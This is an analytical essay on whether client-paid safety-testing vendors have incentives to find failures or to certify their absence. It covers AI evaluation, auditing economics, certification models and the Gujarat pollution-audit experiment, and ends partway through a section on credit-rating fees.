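# Whether Safety-Testing Vendors Are Paid to Find Failures or to Certify Their Absence

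## What safety-testing vendors sell, and to whom

In third-party safety testing, an outside organisation (the vendor) examines a product, or the way a company builds and runs it, for ways it could fail or do harm. Makers of driverless cars, software and AI models all buy such testing. The vendor may be a commercial firm or a non-profit, and the organisation being examined (the client) usually chooses and pays it. Customers, passengers, insurers, regulators and the public then act on the result without having commissioned it. Most of these relying parties have no good way of checking the product themselves.

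A safety-testing vendor can sell a list of failures, which the client's engineers use to repair the system, and a statement of assurance, which the client shows to others, such as a customer who will not sign a contract without one. A client that wants a repair list gets little for its fee if the vendor finds no failures, but one that wants assurance hopes for that result, because an adverse finding (a reported flaw or failed requirement that the client would rather not make public) can make it lose the sale for which it wanted the statement.

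Accountants sell both consulting and assurance, and distinguish them by whom the work is for. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015), a national edition of the international standard, describes consulting as generally "only for the use and benefit of the client", with a scope the client and consultant agree on. An assurance engagement aims to reach a conclusion that gives other people more confidence.

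The same vendor may do both jobs in turn. A client will often pay for a readiness review, fix the problems it finds, and then pay for the formal assurance. *Three-party relationship*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), warns vendors to limit their role in the readiness review, since a vendor that helped design the client's controls would later be judging its own work.

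### The services and their readers

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines a test as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The vendor delivers measurements, sometimes compared with agreed reference values. The usual readers are the client's engineers or another vendor that will use the measurements in its own work.

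In an audit, the auditor gathers information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements specified before the audit starts. Those requirements can be quite general, but the audit can miss a danger that none of them covers. The auditor then produces a report with a conclusion for the client's management, and often for outside parties who rely on it.

Certification goes one step further. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the former international association of the bodies that vet certifiers, defines it as a "third-party attestation" about a product, process, system or person. An attestation is a formal statement that someone has shown that the requirements are met. The client can show the certificate to anyone, but the detailed findings usually stay in the client's files. The ISO text in *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European data-infrastructure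 project Gaia-X, adds that such a statement conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope and time. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the US standards institute's handbook, divides the work into four phases. In planning, the rules and goals are set. In discovery, the testers map the network and compare what they find with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses, often several in combination, to prove that they exist, since an automated scanner can only flag that they may. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document for the client's managers and technical staff that describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and recommends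 repairs.

Buyers use penetration tests both to find flaws and to gain assurance that a system is secure, so the name of the service does not show which they are buying. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines the test as a method for "gaining assurance" in a system's security by trying to breach it, but also recommends it as a great way of finding vulnerabilities. A passage in *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, from Ministry of Testing's glossary for software testers, puts more weight on assurance. It compares the test to a financial audit, a check on whether the client's own staff are catching flaws, and advises against treating it as the main way to find them.

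A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The reward is a contingent payment, meaning one that depends on what the tester finds or concludes. The client receives reports of individual flaws, but no opinion on the system as a whole. It decides which reports are valid and may publish them after fixing the flaws.

AI evaluation is the loosest of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or characterises the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that run them. The paper reserves "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, and "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based process meant to provide assurance. An evaluator typically delivers scores on a set of tasks and an account of what the model can do or tends to do. The developer sees these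 results first, and outsiders may later see some of them in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model.

People have confused evaluation with audit. METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced AI agents can do, worked with early versions of this arrangement, and readers took it for an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR should not be considered to have audited the models GPT-4 or Claude. The work was informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and it did not provide meaningful oversight.

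### Who pays and who bears the harm

The accountants' scheme has the same three parties, called the practitioner, the responsible party and the users. ICAEW allows the responsible party, the users or both to hire the practitioner, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants also allows legislatures and other third parties to do so. The client-pays model, in which the tested organisation chooses and pays its own tester (credit-rating agencies call it issuer-pays), is common but not part of the definition of assurance.

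It is so common for the client to pay for practical reasons. A vendor cannot examine unreleased source code, a vehicle's internal logs or a model's weights unless the owner grants access. The client also has a reason to pay, because it gains directly from a sale that the report makes possible. The parties who rely on the report are scattered, and a serious test would cost each of them far more than it is worth to them individually. Any one of them who did pay could hardly stop the rest from reading the result for free. Many do not know in advance that they will need a test. For example, a pedestrian whom a driverless car hits next year will not know to commission one this year. The vendor may not know who they are either, since a client can put the report on its website for anyone to read.

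The harm falls largely on those same people. Brundage and colleagues point out that users, insurers and investors bear the risks of advanced AI but have little ability to scrutinise its outcomes. A client whose product fails also suffers, through lawsuits, recalls and damage to its reputation, but it seldom loses as much as the victims do.

The label "third-party" can be misleading here. ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's control and interest, regardless of who signs the contract. An assessment by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser, is second-party. A third-party assessor must be independent of the object's provider and have no user interest in it. A consultant who acts on the client's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if the consultant comes from an outside firm. The standard also distinguishes independence, which is freedom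 from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A vendor can be separately owned and managed and still strongly prefer a particular result.

### Three industries

Driverless-car companies buy from test tracks, simulation and engineering firms, and large inspection companies such as TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions. Some of these vendors run physical tests, and others review the company's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so they often buy testing to learn how safe their vehicles are or to give partners and cities more than their own word. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval from a national authority, which relies on tests by a technical service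 it has designated. The client gets the full report, a European authority gets the test results, and passengers see at most a published summary.

Cybersecurity has the most developed market, with penetration-testing firms, audit and certification companies, and bug-bounty platforms. Many clients buy because of a law or contract. The *Essential Guide to Penetration Testing* (2025) from LRQA, which sells such tests, says that the payment-card industry's security standard and the EU's DORA rules for financial firms require one, while the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 only recommends it. Others buy because their own customers demand a certificate or because they worry about a break-in. The tested organisation may be the buyer even where the state sets the quality standard. Britain's CHECK scheme covers tests of government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure,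 and NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* defines the customer as the organisation that contracts with the testing company. Clients normally keep penetration-test reports private, because the reports amount to instructions for an attacker, but they share certificates freely.

AI has few safety-testing vendors, and they are young. They include commercial firms and non-profits such as METR. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers took part in evaluations voluntarily and mostly under confidential, one-off contracts, and that evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. System cards did not always name the evaluators.

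Developers want different things from these arrangements. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three functions: confirming the developer's own evaluations, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The first is close to assurance and the last is close to consulting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) identifies consumers, regulators, funders and the press as eventual audiences for evaluation scores, and notes that consumers use the scores as stand-ins for capabilities they cannot assess directly.

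### Looking, reporting and wording

Between the signing of a contract and the arrival of a report, a vendor makes three decisions that are easy to run together.

The vendor decides how hard to look for failures within the scope, which is the part of the system it may test and the methods it may use under the contract. This search effort consists of the time, skill and access that the vendor puts into finding failures. The accountants' standard defines detection risk as the risk that the vendor's procedures will miss an existing material error. This is the only component of the overall risk that the vendor directly influences, because it doesn't control how error-prone the subject is or how good the client's own checks are. For "limited" assurance, a vendor may examine fewer items and rely more on questions to the client's staff than it would for "reasonable" assurance, the higher grade.

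The vendor then decides whether to report what it has found, and to whom. A penetration tester who doesn't tell the client about a vulnerability has failed at the job, but the job usually ends with that report, and the client chooses whether to tell anyone else. When a report is meant for publication, it matters a great deal who has editorial control, the power to decide what the report says and leaves out.

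The vendor's last decision is how to word its conclusion, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants sets out a scale of options. In an unmodified conclusion, a vendor giving reasonable assurance states that the information meets the criteria in all material respects, while one giving limited assurance states only that nothing has come to its attention that causes it to believe otherwise. In a qualified conclusion, the vendor approves the subject "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse conclusion it rejects the subject, and in a disclaimer it declines to give an opinion, for instance because a limit on scope kept it from evidence it needed. The choice between "qualified" and "adverse" depends on whether a problem is both material and pervasive, which the vendor decides using professional judgement. Two vendors could therefore search equally hard, disclose the same flaw, and leave their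 readers with quite different impressions.

Pressure on a vendor can affect any one of these decisions without affecting the others. For example, a rule that requires vendors to publish everything they find does not stop a vendor from testing in a way meant to find little.

### What a clean report can mean

A report with no adverse findings may mean that the system is sound. It may also mean that the vendor did not look very hard, or looked only where the contract allowed, or found something and left it out. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the chance, before any testing, that the system has a serious flaw. Let $d$ be the chance that the vendor finds the flaw if it exists, and $r$ the chance that the vendor reports it once found. Assume that the vendor never reports a flaw that is not there. After a clean report, the chance that the system is flawed is

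$$\frac{p(1-dr)}{p(1-dr)+(1-p)}$$

If the chance of a flaw before testing, $p$, is 30%, a clean report from a thorough vendor that finds nine flaws in ten and reports them all lowers that chance to about 4%. If a hurried vendor finds only two in ten and reports both, the chance is about 26%, barely better than with no test. If the thorough vendor reports only half of what it finds, the chance is about 19%. For a flaw outside the scope, the chance that the vendor finds and reports it, $d$, is zero, so a clean report doesn't change the chance that the flaw exists. The relying party may read the same clean conclusion in all these cases.

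The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" as a common flaw in reasoning about AI safety, and it concedes that even expert teams may miss novel ways around a model's safeguards. A clean report is some evidence of absence whenever $d$ and $r$ are above zero, but its strength depends on their values, which the conclusion does not include. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, called the "expectations gap", which is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the narrower job that auditors take on.

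A partial remedy is for vendors to publish how they looked for failures along with their conclusion. The accountants' standard requires a limited-assurance report to include an informative summary of the procedures, because a reader cannot understand the conclusion without knowing what the vendor did to reach it. A certificate that states only the conclusion lacks this information, and system cards for AI models often omit details of the method.

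## How fees, renewal and the cost of a missed failure set search effort

A vendor that tests for an extra day must pay its staff for that day whether or not they find a flaw, so it will choose to test longer only if finding one is worth enough to it. That value depends partly on the contract, and partly on how the client will treat the vendor afterwards and what happens to the vendor if it misses a flaw. A small model shows how these factors add up.

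### The incentive condition

Suppose the system has a serious flaw with probability $\pi$ (written $p$ in the arithmetic on clean reports above). The vendor searches for $e$ days, and each day costs it $c$. If the flaw exists, the vendor finds it with probability $p(e)$. This probability rises with effort but flattens out, because testers look in the likeliest places first. For now, assume that the vendor reports whatever it finds. Its income then has four parts:

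- The client pays a fixed fee $F$, whatever the result.
- The client pays a bonus $B$ if the vendor finds the flaw. In most contracts $B$ is zero.
- The client may give the vendor future business worth $V$. It does so with probability $r_0$ after a clean report and $r_1$ after an adverse one.
- If the vendor misses the flaw, an accident, an attacker or a later tester may expose it, and people may trace the miss to the vendor. This happens with probability $q$ and costs the vendor $L$ in damages and lost clients.

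The vendor's expected profit is

$$F - ce + \pi p(e)(B + r_1V) + (1-\pi p(e))\,r_0V - \pi(1-p(e))\,qL$$

One more day of searching raises the chance of a finding by $\pi p'(e)$, where $p'(e)$ is the increase in $p(e)$ from that extra day. When a finding comes, the vendor collects $B$, has a renewal chance of $r_1$ instead of $r_0$, and escapes the expected loss $qL$. It does best to stop when the gain from another day just equals the cost:

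$$\pi \, p'(e)\,[B-(r_0-r_1)V+qL]=c$$

The bracketed term is the value of a finding to the vendor. The vendor is in effect paid to find failures if this value is positive and to certify their absence if it is negative, in which case the vendor profits most by searching as little as the contract allows.

The fixed fee $F$ has dropped out, so a client that pays more does not get more search effort unless it can also enforce it. The client can enforce terms such as the number of days and the tools used, but it can't easily tell whether a tester followed up an odd result.

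*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) contains the closest published result to this condition. Its auditor has no bonus or renewal at stake, so the only motive is the last term, $qL$. Effort rises with the chance that the audited project is bad, the chance that someone checks a clean report, and the auditor's loss if the check exposes a miss. The overseer in the paper also chooses how hard to check, which the model above takes as given. An overseer who expects auditors to be careful checks less, which gives auditors less reason to be careful. Committing to a level of checking in advance avoids this problem, though an overseer with good private information about which audits have failed may do better by deciding case by case.

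### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of a flaw is $\pi = 0.5$. If there is a flaw, the chance of finding it in $e$ days of work is $p(e) = 1-\exp(-e/20)$, which is about 63% for 20 days. A day of work costs 1,500 dollars. Future business is worth 400,000 dollars, and the client renews with probability 0.9 after a clean report and 0.6 after an adverse one. A missed flaw that is later exposed costs the vendor 2 million dollars, and there is no bonus.

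An adverse finding therefore costs the vendor 0.3 × 400,000 = 120,000 dollars in expected business. If the chance of exposure $q$ is 2%, a finding saves it only 40,000 dollars in expected losses. The bracket is −80,000, so the vendor searches only as much as the contract enforces. The table shows how this changes with the terms. Its last column gives the chance, from the earlier formula, that the system is still flawed after a clean report.

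| Situation | Value of a finding to the vendor | Days of search | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ = 2% | −$80,000 | Contract minimum | Depends on the minimum | Depends on the minimum |
| $q$ = 10% | $80,000 | 6 | 25% | 43% |
| $q$ = 10%, findings do not affect renewal | $200,000 | 24 | 70% | 23% |
| The same, with a $200,000 bonus | $400,000 | 38 | 85% | 13% |

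Removing the renewal penalty lengthens the search from about 6 days to 24 without raising the fee or adding to the vendor's liability. The bonus also lengthens the search, but it makes it harder to assume that the vendor never reports a flaw that isn't there.

The vendor needs more than a positive bracket to search voluntarily. The first day of searching adds one twentieth to the chance of detecting the flaw, and the flaw exists only half the time, so a finding must be worth more than 60,000 dollars to cover that day's cost. In this example, the bracket turns positive when $q$ passes 6%, but the vendor starts to search voluntarily only when $q$ passes 9%.

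The threshold is much higher for rare flaws. If the chance of a flaw is 5% instead of 50%, a finding must be worth more than $600,000 to prompt any voluntary search, and even the most generous terms in the table fall short. This matters for products that already work well most of the time, because their remaining failures may be rare but very costly to other people.

### The same contract with a different client

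The renewal probabilities depend on why the client bought the test. The client in the example wanted assurance, so it was less likely to rehire the vendor after an adverse finding. A client that wants a list of problems to fix may drop a vendor that found nothing.

Suppose the second client renews with probability 0.6 after a clean report and 0.9 after a finding, the reverse of the first client's probabilities. The renewal term now adds 120,000 dollars to the value of a finding. Even when $q$ is only 2%, the bracket is 160,000 dollars, and the vendor searches for about 20 days and finds the flaw 63% of the time. The same vendor would have done the minimum for the first client on the same terms, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the contract.

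Laws that require a certificate can make a client who wants failures found care more about getting a pass. *Rating Agencies*, a paper on credit ratings, argues that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than payment by issuers has, and calls much of the concern about issuer payment a distraction. In the model, the two causes seem to work together. A legal requirement makes a pass more valuable to the client, and the power to choose next year's vendor lets the client reward a vendor that grants one.

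### What a vendor does with a flaw it already knows about

Once the vendor has found a flaw, its search cost is sunk. It expects $B + r_1V$ if it reports the flaw and $r_0V - qL$ if it hides it, where $q$ is the chance that a concealed flaw is exposed and $L$ is the resulting loss. It therefore reports the flaw whenever the same bracket, with these values of $q$ and $L$, is positive.

Those values are likely to be larger. Clients and courts may forgive a tester who missed something difficult, but they are much less likely to forgive one who saw it and said nothing. Concealment also leaves evidence, including notes, screenshots and colleagues' memories. In the earlier case, where $q$ is 2%, the vendor would rather not search. But if hiding a known flaw costs 10 million dollars instead of 2 million, the expected loss is 200,000 dollars, which exceeds the 120,000 in lost business, so the vendor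 reports a flaw if it happens to find one.

Heavy penalties for concealment, with light ones for carelessness, therefore make it safer for the vendor not to know.

### Future fees and the size of the vendor

The $V$ in the model goes back to *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), by the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains that her argument starts from the cost of getting to know a client. An auditor has lower costs in later years because it has learned how the client's business runs. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below cost in the first year ("low-balling") and recover the money through later fees that exceed their costs. The auditor loses this excess, $V$, if the client leaves early, so the client has leverage over the auditor.

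By the same reasoning, future fees can also deter cheating, because an auditor that cheats for one client risks losing the fees from its other clients if they find out. A larger firm has more fees to lose. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) also gives a widely used definition of audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. This probability corresponds to the product $dr$ in the formula for a clean report.

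The invented example shows how strong the size effect could be. If the vendor has fifty clients, each worth 400,000 dollars, and an exposed miss would drive away the other forty-nine, $L$ is 19.6 million dollars. Even at a 2% chance of exposure, a finding is worth 272,000 dollars to the vendor, which searches for about 30 days.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach "very vague". In the model, that link holds only if other clients leave after an honest miss as well as after a cover-up. If they leave only after a cover-up, a larger bond makes a vendor more likely to report a failure but no more likely to search for one.

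The partner who runs an audit may have different incentives from the firm. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes the research on firm size as inconclusive and notes that a partner's career can depend heavily on one account even when the firm's survival does not. Such a partner may have a large personal $V$ but only a small share of $L$, so the firm's bond may have little effect on the audit.

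### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out when the fear of losing public trust is enough by itself to keep a certifier honest. In each period of his model, a new producer brings one product whose quality only the producer knows. A certifier can inspect the product for a fee and announce the truth, or skip the inspection and sell the top grade for a bribe, which Strausz calls capture. Buyers learn the real quality once they use the product, and after one false certificate they never trust that certifier again.

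Let $f$ be the fee and $k$ the cost of an inspection, on a scale where product quality runs from 0 to 1. Let $\delta$ be the value to the certifier today of one dollar next period, and $\lambda$ the share of a bribe's value that reaches it. (A favour, such as extra consulting work, is worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer.) Strausz's condition for honesty then amounts to

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(1-2f)(f-k)\ge\lambda(1-f)$$

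The left side is the value of all future honest work. A share $1-2f$ of producers buy a certificate, and the certifier earns $f-k$ on each. The right side is the largest bribe a producer would pay, as valued by the certifier. If inspections are free and bribes come in cash, so that $\lambda = 1$, honesty is possible only if the certifier values a dollar earned next period at about 85 cents or more. If only a fifth of the bribe's value reaches the certifier, 54 cents is enough.

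Cheap certification is suspect because a certifier that earns little from honest work has little to lose by cheating. Strausz found that keeping a certifier honest may even require a higher fee than an ordinary monopolist would charge. A higher fee deters producers of middling quality from seeking certification, which raises the average quality and price of uncertified products, so the worst producers gain less from a false certificate. He also found that honesty is easiest to sustain when one certifier does all the work, because several certifiers sharing the same jobs would each have less future income to protect.

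Future fees seem to threaten honesty in DeAngelo's account of low-balling but to protect it in Strausz's account, because the vendor loses them for different reasons. In low-balling, the income at risk depends on keeping one client happy, so it belongs in $V$. Strausz's producers each use the vendor only once, so none of them can punish an adverse finding by taking its business elsewhere. All the vendor's future income then depends on public trust and belongs in $L$.

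This distinction bears on Strausz's criticism of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that restricted auditors' consulting work for the companies they audit. He warned that the Act might make capture more tempting by reducing the future income of honest auditors. His warning would hold if auditors lost consulting work mainly through public disgrace. But to the extent that the audited company could withdraw the work because it disliked a finding, removing that work should make capture less tempting.

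Strausz also assumed that buyers always discover a false certificate, so that $q$ is effectively 1. He acknowledged that imperfect detection would need a more complicated theory. Reputation is a much weaker incentive than in his model when flaws may stay hidden for years or when nobody can trace them to a particular test. A vendor can also protect its reputation by making its misses harder to trace, for example by being vague about what it tested. A VoxEU column on rating agencies makes the general point that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliable ratings.

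A vendor's mix of business also matters. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models credit-rating agencies that rate complex securities alongside other products. In the model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings every time, because it can profit at the expense of that reputation. By the same logic, reputation would be a poor way to control a vendor that relies entirely on one new kind of product.

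Raising $L$ by law is an alternative, but it can reduce trust in certificates. In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston model certifiers that sometimes make honest mistakes. If certifiers are liable for those mistakes, they need contracts with contingent payments. When organisations need a certificate at almost any price, raising the certifiers' liability reduces outsiders' trust. Making the certified organisation liable for false statements has a strong deterrent effect and increases trust.

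### Certificates that reveal little

A certifier can also leave outsiders poorly informed without taking a bribe or hiding anything improperly. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) finds that in a class of markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Sellers pay even for a certificate that reveals very little, because buyers would think the worst of a product without one. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This complicates Strausz's case for a single certifier, because concentration may help keep a certifier honest but give it less reason to be informative.

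Pass/fail certificates are common, and *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory. A vendor that only has to decide whether a product clears a low bar has no commercial reason to look for failures beyond that bar.

Pollrich and Wagner, however, argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less precise disclosure can reduce the threat of capture, because it limits the bribes a certifier can extract. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, argues that an auditor can also benefit from being vague with the client during the work. Suppose an auditor will accept any value for an asset within 1 of her own estimate. If she tells the manager that her estimate is 5, he reports 6. If she gives him only a range, she can steer his figure towards hers without revealing the highest figure she would accept. A safety tester that describes its tests exactly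 runs a similar risk, because the client can tune the product to pass them.

Matsuno's model is also a reason not to read too much into pass rates. More than 99% of American public companies receive a clean audit opinion. Captured auditors would produce that figure, but so would auditors who got their clients to correct the accounts before the final report.

### Bias without calculation

The analysis so far assumes that the vendor weighs gains against losses, which Moore and colleagues think is usually wrong. They argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among auditors and that unconscious bias is far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it, examine contrary evidence more harshly, and sincerely believe they have been fair. Brundage and colleagues warn that deliberate or unconscious bias could turn client-paid AI audits into rubber-stamping.

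The psychologists call this gradual process "moral seduction" and sketch how it might unfold over four years. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering it up together, though neither needed to decide at the start to be dishonest. The auditor's role makes this easier, since people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

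*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes laboratory experiments that compared participants' public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The match between the two suggests that participants believed their own biased assessments.

In the model, this kind of bias lowers $p(e)$ without changing $e$. Suppose a tester works the full 24 days that find the flaw 70% of the time, but persuades himself to dismiss a third of the real flaws he comes across. The chance of a finding falls to about 47%, while his timesheet looks the same. A larger $L$ does little to correct this if the tester doesn't think he is missing anything. Moore and colleagues add that even people who see the risk tend to prefer an uncertain future penalty to a certain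 loss of income now, so $qL$ may affect their decisions less than its dollar value suggests.

Their preferred remedy is to make auditors promptly accountable to respected experts within their own firm whose opinions they can't guess in advance. Arthur Andersen, which audited the failed energy company Enron, had such a group, but the firm's leaders overruled its advice on the Enron account.

The accounting scholar Mark Nelson replied that reformers should trust the profession and gather more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson had a point about the data, though. Moore and colleagues conceded that the evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors harms audits was only indirect, and experiments on bias do not show how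 much bias remains after a firm's reviews and checklists.

### Pride, skill and mission

The model also leaves out nonfinancial reasons to search. Many testers enjoy finding flaws and would be ashamed to miss one. By the example's rough numbers, when $q$ is 2%, the vendor would have to be willing to give up more than 140,000 dollars for a finding before it searched a day longer than the contract required. An individual tester who doesn't bear the cost of lost renewals needs far less motivation, and may keep working in the evening.

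Skill also changes the results. When $q$ is 10%, a better tester who covers the same ground twice as fast at the same daily cost would search for about 10 days instead of 6, and the chance of finding the flaw would rise from 25% to 63%. But when the bracket is negative, the vendor has no financial reason to put its best people on the job.

Some vendors have a mission other than profit. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier of products' environmental quality that cares about both revenue and social welfare. The more weight it puts on revenue, the stronger its incentive to mislead consumers. A non-profit tester may put little weight on revenue but still need a client's cooperation to do its work. If an adverse report could end that cooperation, the non-profit has its own $V$, even if the client pays it nothing.

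## What happens when the tested firm chooses and pays the tester

To find out whether client-paid vendors are lenient with their clients, researchers need to estimate what a careful and honest vendor would have reported. They can rarely do this in safety testing. Other inspection markets offer better comparisons because, in some cases, a second inspector measured the same thing soon afterwards, a vendor changed whom it charged, or a new competitor entered the market.

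### Reported and true pollution in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, industrial plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the air and water leaving the plant, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new licence every two years, and they could lose the licence for a false report. Plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers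 that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
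- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, meaning second, independent tests of a sample of the auditor's work. They repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

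Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers, but the back-checks put 59% over it. Auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a made-up reading would pass without standing out. Of their readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

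The regulator learned almost nothing from a passing particulate reading. Even if every plant that the auditors failed was over the limit, a pass lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

The next table covers all the pollutants together and combines the paper's estimates for the two groups of plants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
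| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess of reported passes | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Some auditors still skewed their results. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to see more truthful reports. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a substantial difference because readings varied widely. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than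 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false passes. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the high readings were genuine, partly because those plants had records of past violations.

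### What changed the auditors' behaviour

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from plants no longer making the payments themselves. Each plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The fee also nearly doubled, so the effect of changing who paid can't be separated from the effect of paying more.

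Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the reform would have done much alone. An auditor who got a higher fee without any checks could keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants would still have chosen their auditors, so auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant under the new system than under the old one, so the old system's results can't have come just from dishonest firms that stayed out of the new one. The higher fee didn't make honesty especially profitable either. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees per audit, while average pay rose by 21,000.

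Paying for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. But the bonus began at every plant under the new system at the same time, so this comparison is not randomised, and something else may have changed at those plants that year.

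A smaller result bears more directly on client-paid testing. At plants that still chose and paid their own auditors, audit firms reported more accurately if a back-checker had recently visited one of their clients. The researchers think these firms had realised that back-checks could now happen anywhere. The evidence, which they call tentative, suggests that a higher risk of exposure ($q$ in the incentive condition) can make reports more accurate even when the client pays for them.

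Two years is also a short time for a market to adapt. Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Paying for a rating

Credit ratings, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, allow a closer look at payment because the two main rival agencies changed whom they charged at different times. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

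*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in bond quality can't explain this, since both agencies were rating the same bonds.

In the sample of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimated the resulting interest savings at $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

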